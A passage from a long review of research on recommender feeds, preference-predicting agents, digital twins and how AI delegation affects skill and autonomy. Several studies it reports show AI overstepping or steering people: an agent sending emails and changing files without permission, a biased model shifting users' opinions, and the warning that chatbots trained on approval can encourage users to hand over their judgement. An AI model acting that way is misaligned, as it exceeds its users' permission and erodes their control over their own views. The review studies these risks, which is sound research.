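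But 60% of the people offered an ideal recommendation turned it down, although the alternative was a random article. Khambatta and colleagues then had everyone read the recommended article anyway, so that they could compare whole groups. They found no sign that the benefits depended on whether people had chosen the article, but on a real feed, people who skip an article get nothing from it.

Participants also reported the benefit themselves, after reading a single article. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Someone who believes that reading finance tips is good for them will probably say both that they would ideally read them and that they feel better off afterwards, whether or not they ever save any money. A quick rating of what someone would "ideally" read may also depend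 more on what sounds respectable than on reflection.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's existing feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

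The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger and more hostility toward the other political side. Users still slightly preferred them overall to posts in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed's, by 0.18. The gap between what engages people and what they say they want was therefore mostly limited to political posts.

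Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The researchers avoided this narrowing when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform that could draw on millions might find civil opponents whom people would be glad to read.

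The simulated feed used ratings people had already given, so it does not test whether an algorithm could predict those ratings. It also does not show that the ratings were reflective. For example, on a Sunday Ruth might want to understand people who vote differently from her, but then say no to all of their tweets when rating them.

Researchers can also ask people about their values in general instead of about single posts. Stanford University (2026) describes a study that scored people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) against their own value profiles. X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fitted them. The team has built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values a user states, but warns that the extension could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

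### Asking in plain language

Ruth's request for short anatomy lessons and nothing angry does not fit a list of ratings or values, but the recommender built in *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) accepts requests in ordinary language. Most recommenders score an item with a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance that the user will like or comment on it. CTRL-Rec adds a prediction of how well the item satisfies the user's request. Asking a large language model to judge every item for each new request would take far too long, so the researchers had one judge a large sample of requests and films in advance, then trained a faster model to imitate its judgements.

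The weight given to a user's request matters as much as the quality of the prediction. Suppose a clip of a quarrel scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for fitting Ruth's request, while an anatomy lesson scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the request counts for 20% of the total, the quarrel ranks higher, by 0.74 to 0.42. The two tie when the request counts for about 43%, and at 60% the lesson leads by 0.66 to 0.42. A company could therefore interpret Ruth's request perfectly and still show her the quarrel. Carroll and colleagues expect platforms to tune the weight, but say platforms could easily let users do it.

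Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried CTRL-Rec for eight minutes and only ordinary genre and decade filters for another eight. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing what they wanted at 6.2 with CTRL-Rec and 3.2 without it, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 with it and 4.9 without. They marked about the same share of films as interesting, 16% with CTRL-Rec and 14% without, so the researchers found no loss of engagement.

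In this study the request had a weight of 0.995, which left almost none for engagement, so the results provide little evidence on how to balance the two. The participants were also film enthusiasts looking for something to watch, with no obvious conflict between impulse and plan. A typed request can itself be impulsive, and Ruth might well type "more quarrels" at eleven at night.

### Reflection inside the feed

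Compass, the YouTube Shorts extension, tries to get people to reflect while they are scrolling. Barua and colleagues designed it that way because people rarely use controls that they have to leave the feed to find. It works as follows:

1. The user names something to see more of or to avoid, or accepts a suggestion. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, for example, Compass offers to create a preference for avoiding them. It then drafts a list of the kinds of video the preference covers.
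2. YouTube loads upcoming clips in advance. For each one, Compass collects the title, other details and three still images, and an AI model writes a description.
3. Compass calculates how similar the description is to each preference. If the result is close to the cut-off, it asks the user during the clip whether this is the sort of thing they meant, and revises the list accordingly.
4. It removes clips that match an "avoid" preference before they appear.
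5. If fewer than 6% of clips over 48 hours match a "see more" preference, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's recommender will offer more. If this works too slowly, it inserts videos directly.
6. From time to time, it summarises what the user has been watching and how their preferences have changed the feed.

In the fifth step, Compass addresses Kleinberg and colleagues' problem by giving YouTube the behaviour the user might have shown if they had acted on their considered preferences.

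Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full system, and the other seven used a simpler version that made them open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. Clips matching a "see more" preference made up 49.3% of the feed with the full system and 20.3% with the simpler version. Users of the full system spent 58.7% of their watching time on such clips, compared with 21.0% for the other group.

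Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for users of the simpler version, who made one change in total. Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements in the feed itself, while one person with the simpler version forgot it was there. This is good evidence that people will keep adjusting a feed if they are offered the chance, even though they rarely use such controls in ordinary life.

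It is weaker evidence that people got what they wanted on reflection. Compass users gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but with so few people the differences could be due to chance. The two versions did not differ significantly in how well they kept out content that people wanted to avoid, which is what Ruth most needs. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, paid them $80 each, and mainly sought people aged 18 to 24. The 49.3% measures agreement with a list that Compass had helped people write. Of the 80 preferences its users created, 18 came directly from the feed, where Compass makes its suggestions, so Compass may have given people some of these preferences rather than helped them notice ones they already had.

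### A sleep campaign that kept people up

A recommender can also learn the wrong thing from an attempt to help its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

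The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between one and five in the morning, and 2.18% more overall. In the eighth week after the campaign, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would watch. When those people watched the reminders, the recommender detected their interest and kept acting on it after the campaign ended. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games in treated users' feeds was about 4% larger than in the control group's, and the share of books was about 2% smaller. The categories that gained most tended to be those that people interested in celebrities already watched.

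The effect is surprisingly large for a change that boosted at most one video per person. Luo and colleagues argue that simple persuasion or novelty would not explain why the effect outlasted the campaign and spread across many categories. But the reminders might also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content, which could explain both its persistence and its spread, so the researchers ran further analyses to distinguish advertising from learning by the recommender. As a check on the experiment, they also confirmed that people who never opened the app at night did not change their use.

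They describe the result as a closer match between the feed and what people want, and the feed did match people's behaviour more closely. But watch time doesn't show whether those people wanted to be awake at three in the morning, since longer sessions are compatible with either column of Ruth's table. If Ruth watched a favourite actor tell her to go to bed, the recommender would have evidence that she liked the actor, but not that she wanted to sleep.

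### Choices, instructions and digital twins

An agent that acts for Ruth in many areas needs a more general picture of her than a video feed does. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of giving an agent that picture. In the study, 267 Americans chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to make such choices for them. An agent that received the earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of the person's choices in a new set of lotteries, while one that received the instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as it did from the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices, so the information can be put into words, but people have trouble doing so.

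People also chose which of the two agents should act for them, and they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one. This is a problem for any approach that relies on users to recognise a good delegate.

Past choices improved predictions most for people who often made the reversal Allais described, as Savage did before he reconsidered. An agent that perfectly predicted Savage's original answers would get a perfect score in this experiment while repeating what he came to regard as a mistake. Ellis and Huang show which information predicts people's choices, but they don't establish which information better predicts what people would endorse.

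Some companies and researchers go further and build "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two early studies with encouraging results. In one, twins based on two-hour interviews were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers. In the other, twins based on more than 500 survey questions reached 88%.

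Peng and colleagues then ran 19 new studies on the second group and their twins, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They calculated accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

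| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, answers drawn at random | 0.629 |
| Nothing, language model's own answers | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 |

Adding hundreds of answers to demographics such as age, sex and income made no significant difference to the twins' accuracy. The full twins did distinguish between people better, with an average correlation between twins' and people's answers of 0.20, compared with 0.145 for twins based on demographics alone. But 0.20 is still low, since a perfect match would be 1. A twin of Ruth would mostly answer like a typical accountant of her age and income, and might miss whatever makes her want to be a nurse. Newer models may do better, but they would need to pass the same comparison with demographics. An accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it sounds,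 because random answers score 63%.

People can feel well represented by a model that does not represent them well. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), twelve people in the UK helped build agents to express their preferences about household energy. They corrected their agent's description of them and tried the agent out in an interview. Most came to think it represented them well, and some felt it put their preferences better than they could. The people and their agents then separately answered questions about five energy scenarios. Agreement between each person and their agent was mixed, and the agents' answers were more decisive and more alike than the people's. Fell calls taking part in the design a possible "overtrust engine", meaning that it may lead people to trust their agents too much.

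Twelve people are too few to estimate how often this happens. Few people have settled views on energy, so part of the disagreement may also have come from people changing their minds. But the finding suggests that Ruth might trust an adviser more after spending an hour correcting its description of her, even if its advice was no better.

### Patients who cannot be asked

Doctors sometimes need to know the preferences of a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia. Under the standard of substituted judgement, a relative or other surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and the instructions that exist often don't cover the case at hand.

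In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would use large surveys in which people described themselves and said what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would most likely have chosen. The personalised predictor that Villiger considered is a later version that would also use the patient's own records.

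The predictor would not have to be very accurate to match human surrogates. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes surrogates as often inaccurate and under great stress. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says they do no better than chance, but adds that research has not yet shown how AI compares. It also cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of someone's past preferences would often be wrong about their current ones.

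Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors are unnecessary if a patient's records contain relevant evidence, because people can read it themselves with more context than a model preserves. If the records contain no such evidence, the predictors are unhelpful, because they will produce something plausible that depends at best on what similar people want. This resembles Villiger's argument about choosing a new career, but the first half is less convincing here. The evidence may be scattered across ten years of messages that a daughter at a hospital bedside has no time to read, and a search tool that found the relevant passages would help her. Marchegiani is right that she should see the passages themselves. The digital twin results give some support to the second half, since a great deal of personal data added little to what demographics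 alone could predict.

These predictors are also unusually hard to check, because most of the patients they are meant for will never be able to say whether the prediction was right. Researchers could test the predictors on healthy volunteers, but the volunteers would be guessing how they would feel about an illness they had not had.

### A trial that could settle the question

Unlike those patients, Ruth can be asked months later, after she has had time to think, whether she stands by the result. That would be the most direct test of whether a system served her reflective preferences. Trials of that length are feasible. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared three ways of ranking a social media feed over two months, with weekly surveys about online dialogue, partisan animosity and people's experience of the platform. A similar year-long trial could randomly assign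 several thousand people to an ordinary feed, one that follows their written requests, or one like Compass.

Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring the outcome by people's dissatisfaction, which they define as the extent to which people, looking back, would prefer some other course that was readily available. Researchers could measure this by showing people a sample of what their feed offered in an ordinary week, next to what a rival feed would have offered, and asking which week they would rather have had. They should include people who stopped using the app, since otherwise the most dissatisfied would be missing from the results.

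The feed might have changed the standard by which people judged it. Researchers could ask people at the start, after a few days' thought and a conversation with someone, how they wanted to spend their time, and also judge the year by those answers. If people in the Compass group were more satisfied than the others by both standards, that would be strong evidence that an algorithm can serve reflective preferences. If they were more satisfied only by the later standard, they might have learned something or the feed might have worn them down. Random assignment would help because the groups would want much the same things on average at the start, so the feeds would probably have caused any large difference a year later. If the Compass group were no more satisfied by either standard, the match between a feed and a list of preferences would look much less important.

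The trial should measure people's approval of the result separately from their approval of the system making the decision. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students mostly rated an AI agent's work as successful, yet some regretted that it had sent emails or changed files without their permission. One had asked the agent to send an email but still expected it to check first. Ruth could similarly be pleased with her insurance plan but annoyed that the system had not asked her.

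A trial of careers advice would take much longer. Researchers could randomly assign different advisers to people thinking of changing careers, then ask them five years later whether they would make the same decision again. An accountant who was glad she had stayed and a nurse who was glad she had retrained would both count as successes, so researchers would have to compare how many people in each group had regrets. They would also need to ask what advice people had received and ignored, because an adviser could score well by telling everyone to do what they already planned to do.

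## Evidence on what delegation does to attention, skill and judgement

An adviser that left Ruth with no regrets could still have made her worse at making up her own mind, as Mill's and Carr's arguments suggest. It could also have freed up evenings for her to work out what she wanted, as Whitehead's argument suggests. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions, but mostly on tasks that have a right answer, and her choice about nursing may not have one.

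### What people do with the time they save

Paying others to do chores, a form of delegation much older than software, seems to make people happier. *Buying time promotes happiness* reports that among 6,271 people in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands, those who spent money on time-saving services were more satisfied with their lives. According to Medical Xpress (2017), this was true of people on low incomes as well as high ones. People who buy such services may differ from others in other ways, so the researchers also had 60 adults spend $40 on saving time one weekend and $40 on a material purchase on another. They were happier after saving time. But the experiment was small, and free time can make people happier without leading them to think more about anything important.

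Danaher hoped, more modestly, that assistants would relieve people whose attention is already overstretched. He relied on Mullainathan and Shafir's work on scarcity. In a 2013 experiment from that work, shoppers at a New Jersey mall considered how they would pay for a car repair, then took a reasoning test. Poorer shoppers did worse when the imagined bill was $1,500 than when it was $150, while the size of the bill made no difference to richer shoppers' results. The same researchers found that Indian sugar-cane farmers did worse on such tests before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it.

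Later results are mixed. In 2016, Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang compared low-income Americans shortly before and shortly after payday and found no difference in how well they did on cognitive tests. In 2021, Michael O'Donnell and colleagues repeated twenty experiments from the wider literature on scarcity. Some of the original findings held up well and others clearly failed. Supreet Kaur and colleagues provided some of the better evidence that money worries use up attention. They paid some low-income workers in an Indian factory part of their wages early, and those workers then produced about 7% more and made fewer mistakes. Worry about money therefore probably does use up attention in some circumstances, but the factory study relieved it with cash and did not test whether software could do the same.

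Several recent studies examine more directly what people do with the time AI saves them. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including accountancy, teaching and law. Of those who used chatbots, 85% said they moved the saved time to other job tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the tasks the chatbot had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

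Korean workers seem to have rested more. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 of them and found that recent users of AI saved 3.8% of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a forty-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not produce more, and Suh and Oh conclude that people took most of the time saved as leisure on the job. The two surveys' results may differ partly because of their questions. In the Danish survey, people reported what they did with the time, and few employees like to admit being idle. Suh and Oh asked separately about total hours and hours of actual work, then calculated the difference.

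Suh and Oh also asked which tasks gave workers a sense of achievement, a question closer to Whitehead's idea of a better use of effort. The share of time spent on those tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others.

People who save time on each task may still work longer days. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used diaries in which Americans recorded how they had spent the previous day. After ChatGPT appeared, people in occupations more exposed to AI began to work longer than people in less exposed ones. Those in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the range of exposure worked 3.75 hours a week more, relative to those a quarter of the way up. People in more exposed occupations also had less leisure, especially for activities away from screens, such as socialising. The study measured how far AI could affect each occupation, but did not record whether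 each person used it. Still, the result suggests that employers or market competition may determine how the saved time is used.

People have more say at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT also differ from others in other ways, so the researchers estimated its effect by using each household's browsing from before ChatGPT existed to predict how useful the household would find it. Adopters spent much more time on leisure sites and about as much as before on productive activities, such as education and looking for work.

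The same hour of career research may achieve more than it used to, so this evidence against Whitehead may be weaker than it looks. Blank and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that ChatGPT roughly doubled how much people got done in their productive time online. The data also leave out phones and everything people do offline. If Ruth had spent her free evening talking to a friend about nursing, the browsing records would have missed it, and the Danish survey would probably have counted it as leisure. These studies show that people often save time. They provide little evidence that people spend it on reflection, but none was designed to detect that.

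### Automatic enrolment in pensions

The largest test of a delegated personal choice is automatic pension enrolment, which involves no AI. Many employers now enrol workers in a pension plan unless they object. Britain began requiring this in 2012, and more than ten million people have since joined a pension this way. Only about one in ten opts out.

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that at one large American company, 86% of the people hired under automatic enrolment were in the retirement plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it began. There was also some evidence that employees wanted to save more. In a survey by James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues, 68 of every 100 employees said they were saving too little, and 24 planned to raise their contributions within two months. Four months later, only three had done so. On the other hand, many of the people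 Madrian and Shea studied stayed at the default contribution of 3% of pay, including some who would probably have picked a higher rate if they had had to choose.

The long-run gains now look smaller. In 2024, Choi, Laibson and colleagues published an analysis that tracked the money in nine American plans over time. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and that raising contributions automatically each year added another 0.3%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year from automatic enrolment and $150 from the automatic increases.

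Early studies of automatic enrolment in workplace savings plans mostly compared workers soon after they were hired. Without automatic enrolment, many workers join later anyway, so the gap between the groups narrows. Workers who are enrolled often change jobs before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. Many also refuse the yearly increases in their contributions, and only about 40% accepted the first one.

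The newer figures suggest that defaults influence people less than the first studies implied, which is mildly reassuring about autonomy. Many people reconsider when they change jobs or their take-home pay falls. But savings records can't show whether someone who withdrew the money had thought about it and needed it, or had given in to the impatience the default was meant to counter. The records also don't measure attention or judgement. An automatically enrolled worker might use the time saved to plan for retirement more carefully, or might never learn how a pension works.

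### Practising with help and working without it

In the 2000s, the Dutch researcher Christof van Nimwegen, whose experiments Carr made widely known, ran an early test of whether help weakens skill. Volunteers solved a computer puzzle by moving coloured balls between boxes under set rules. The software showed some of them which moves were possible, while the others had to work that out. The people with help did better at first, but the others caught up, planned further ahead and made fewer pointless moves. When both groups came back eight months later, those who had practised without help solved the puzzles nearly twice as fast.

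*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test with modern AI. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four ninety-minute sessions, they practised mathematics with only their textbooks and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of the answer. They then took an exam without AI. The table compares each AI group with the group that practised without AI.

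| | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The tutoring version removed nearly all of the harm, but its large advantage in practice sessions did not carry over to the exam. As *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, the trial does not show that pupils learned more with the tutor than without AI. The practice scores alone would have suggested that both versions were teaching pupils a great deal.

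Other students have learned more with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

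The gains depended on what students used the chatbot for. Most used it to explain ideas, and they kept their advantage. About 9% of the AI users mainly had it write the essay. They handed in better essays than the group without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who let it write may have been less interested to begin with.

This experiment also provides some of the best support for Whitehead. Students who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time on writing and more on reading and looking things up. But they were in a supervised room, with little else to do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, linked generative AI to less time spent studying and less knowledge gained. People seem more likely to give the attention that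 AI frees to the subject when they can't easily leave to do something else.

### Professionals who lose their AI support

Delegation may also weaken skills that experienced people already have. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. Patients were not assigned to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. But the difference is large enough to be worrying, and the doctors had used the system for only a few months.

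Contractor and Reyes review several other studies of what workers can do once they no longer have AI. Shen and Tamkin found that software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test than developers who had learned it without AI. Autor and colleagues found that after working with an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers wrote better without it, but junior ones did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have evidence that customer-support agents learned from an AI that suggested replies. The agents kept some of the improvement when a fault took the system offline.

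Senior lawyers may have gained because they could tell why the assistant's draft was better than theirs, or where it was wrong. Someone who has to take the draft on trust learns less from it. If that is the reason, Ruth could become a better accountant by using AI to check a set of accounts, but learn much less from the same kind of help with nursing, which she knows little about. The Polish doctors don't fit this explanation, because they were experts and still seem to have got worse. One possible reason is that a marker on a screen shows a doctor where to look without giving a reason the doctor could learn from.

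These results support part of McCord's deference loop, since they show that people can lose skill, or fail to gain it, while performing better with help. The loss isn't inevitable, because explanations and hints did less damage than finished answers and sometimes helped.

### Skill and deciding what one wants

Almost all of this research concerns skills. The pupils had to find answers that the examiner already knew, and the doctors had to find growths that were either there or not. None of them had to decide what mattered to them. Mill's objection covers both skills and the ability to decide what matters, but losing a skill need not harm a person's self-government. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of chatbot conversations, that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, to judge what matters to them,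 or to act on that judgement. People who rely on satellite navigation, for example, may forget how to steer by the stars, but they are no less able to go where they want.

Some skills do meet this test. If Ruth forgot how to read an insurance policy, she would find it harder to notice that a plan ignored something she cared about. Persistence may be another. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's work in mathematics and reading. When they later had to work without it, they did worse and were less willing to keep trying. Giving up sooner on a hard problem looks like a small failure of the firmness that Mill valued, though someone who quickly gives up on a fractions problem may still hold firm in decisions about a career.

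### Better decisions that feel less like one's own

A system could also make people feel less in charge without weakening their abilities. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Give Me a Choice* with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights. Every flight ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or an approaching obstacle, and the person had seven seconds to pick an action. The screen displayed six actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out two, four or five of them. In the first nine flights, the one action that would save the drone was always available.

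People who had only one action left made more correct decisions than everyone else, and made them faster. This was almost bound to happen, because their only possible mistake was failing to click. But they felt less autonomous than people with two, four or six options, and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six.

The gap grew as the experiment went on. Between the first flight and the ninth, people's average rating of the work's meaningfulness fell by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale among those with one option, and rose by about a third of a point among those with four. The researchers found no clear effect on how much fun people had.

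Cutting six options to one reduced people's sense of autonomy, but cutting them to two did not noticeably reduce it. This is encouraging for algorithms that filter options rather than make the final choice. Ruth might still feel that she had chosen her insurance if an algorithm gave her a shortlist of three plans, but she might not if it automatically enrolled her in the best one.

The experiment measured how autonomous people felt, and a person can feel in charge without being so. One of the two questions about autonomy asked whether the available actions were so restrictive that people could hardly make their own decisions, and we should expect those with a single button to have said yes. Nobody in the experiment had asked for the restriction, and Ruth might feel differently about a system she had told to narrow things down. Among people who had a real choice, those who felt more autonomous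 also made better decisions, but making good decisions may have made them feel more autonomous.

### Handing over value judgements to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues come closest to studying how people decide what they want. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three things that might leave people with beliefs, values or actions that were not really their own: the chatbot distorting a person's picture of reality, the person handing over a value judgement, and the person handing over a decision or action that depended on their values.

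A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. For value judgements, a case is mild if the person occasionally asks the chatbot what is right but keeps the final say, moderate if they regularly treat it as the judge, and severe if they systematically leave moral questions to it. The rating is none if the chatbot helps the person work out their own values and offers several points of view. Anthropic gives the rates as follows.

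| Level | Value judgements | Decisions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 70 conversations | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |

In the moderate and severe cases, people nearly always asked the chatbot for a verdict, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot gave one, and few people argued with it. When people delegated actions, they often asked it to write a message to a partner or relative and seemed to send the message as written. Some wrote back to say that they regretted sending it and that it hadn't sounded like them.

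These rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for programming and other work. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% showed at least a moderate risk on one of the three measures. For education and careers the figure was under 1%, but this is weak evidence that Ruth's careers adviser is low-risk, because that category presumably includes a lot of homework and job applications, and few conversations about whether to give up a profession.

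In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average, however, when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. A company that trained its chatbot on immediate approval could therefore unintentionally encourage people to hand over their judgement. Risky conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether people's behaviour changed, or the chatbot's, or only the kind of user who leaves ratings.

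The study covers only one company's chatbot, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The researchers checked these models against human ratings and found that over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is a loose standard, because a model could rate a mild case as moderate and still pass, and mild cases of handing over value judgements are three times as common as moderate ones. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

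They also saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether 1,000 moderate or severe conversations came from 1,000 people who each had one bad evening or from ten people who each asked the chatbot for a verdict a hundred times. McCord's argument is about the second group. The study also mostly measured the potential for harm. In the main sample, it found no confirmed case of someone adopting a value judgement that was not their own, but it could have found one only if the person had realised this and said so in the same conversation.

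Asking for a verdict can also help a person work out what they think. Ruth might ask a chatbot whether it would be selfish to retrain, and realise from her irritation at the answer that she had already decided. The study shows that some people hand over judgements about values, and roughly how often this happens in conversation, but it can't show whether they become worse at making such judgements themselves.

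### The study nobody has done

Finding out whether delegating personal choices weakens judgement would mean following the same people for years while they delegated, then testing their judgement without help. A 2020 study of satellite navigation by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot comes close in length. They reported that, among 50 drivers, those who had used it more over their lives were worse at finding their way without it. When 13 of the drivers came back three years later, the heavier users had declined more. But 13 people is a very small group, and the study tested a skill rather than judgement. Nobody has published a similar study of people who let a system choose their insurance, their evening activities or their next job.

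Researchers could recruit several thousand people and randomly offer some of them a free assistant that makes everyday personal choices for them, such as what to buy, which plan to sign up for and how to spend a weekend. A second group would get an assistant that asks what they think, and why, before it recommends anything. A third would get no assistant. Time diaries would record how people used any hours they saved, including time spent thinking or talking about their own plans. Some people would ignore the offer and others would buy an assistant anyway, so the researchers would have to compare everyone who was offered an assistant with everyone who was not, regardless of who used one.

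After three years, all three groups would make some new decisions without AI. Some would have to be of a kind the assistant had never handled, such as whether to accept a job in another city. If people who had delegated their shopping were worse only at shopping, Danaher could fairly say that they had lost a skill they didn't need. If they were also worse at deciding about the job, this would be the first strong evidence for Mill's claim that choosing trains a general ability.

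The hardest part would be marking the answers, since a choice between two jobs, for example, has no correct answer. Researchers could instead test what good judgement requires. They could describe the same choice in two ways and see whether people noticed when their answers conflicted, as Ruth's did about hospitals. They could slip in advice that served a sponsor and count how many people caught it, which would test McCord's prediction that people used to deferring will be the last to notice a system exploiting them. They could also ask people for their reasons, then ask a year later whether they still accepted those reasons.

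Even then, someone who had gradually adopted the assistant's priorities might give consistent answers and stand by them. As in the year-long trial of feeds, the researchers would therefore need a record of what people cared about at the start.

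## When delegation helps and when it harms

Nobody has run such a trial, but people still have to decide which choices to delegate. Some writers think people can do this without first settling whether delegation is good or bad for autonomy in general. Danaher, for example, finds no objection that rules out AI assistants altogether, but several that count against using them for particular tasks. On this conditional view, whether delegation helps or harms depends on the choice, the person and the system, so those who hold it have to explain which features of each matter.

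### Autonomy in one part of a life

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) use the term domain-specific autonomy for people's ability to govern themselves in a particular area of life, which they may have in one area and lack in another. They divide it into two parts. Competence is the ability to make informed judgements in the area. Authenticity requires that the values people bring to it are really theirs, including values they have acquired over time. An AI system can damage either part without affecting the rest of a person's life.

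Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values than about people losing skills. They do not count every loss as a harm. For example, a programmer who comes to depend on an AI assistant may lose some ability to write code alone and still be better able to build what they want.

Using a tool competently depends partly on noticing when it has failed. Someone digging can see that a shovel is damaged, and a radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan. But an AI system's wrong answers often look like its right ones, so people have only the system's general record to go on, and they tend to trust the system too much or too little. Ruth may know that the comparison site picks well three years in four, but she can't tell whether this year's pick is a good one.

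People can also fail to notice a change in their own opinions. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. They had help from a language model that the researchers had biased for or against social media. Their posts tended to lean the model's way, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted it.

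Buijsman and colleagues argue that people must at least be able to become aware of a change in their values, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are. They suspect that small, unnoticed changes add up over years of use. One session about social media is weak evidence for that, but if they are right, the damage would be hard to repair. People can often recover a lost skill by working without the system, though if their values have shifted, they may not think they have lost anything.

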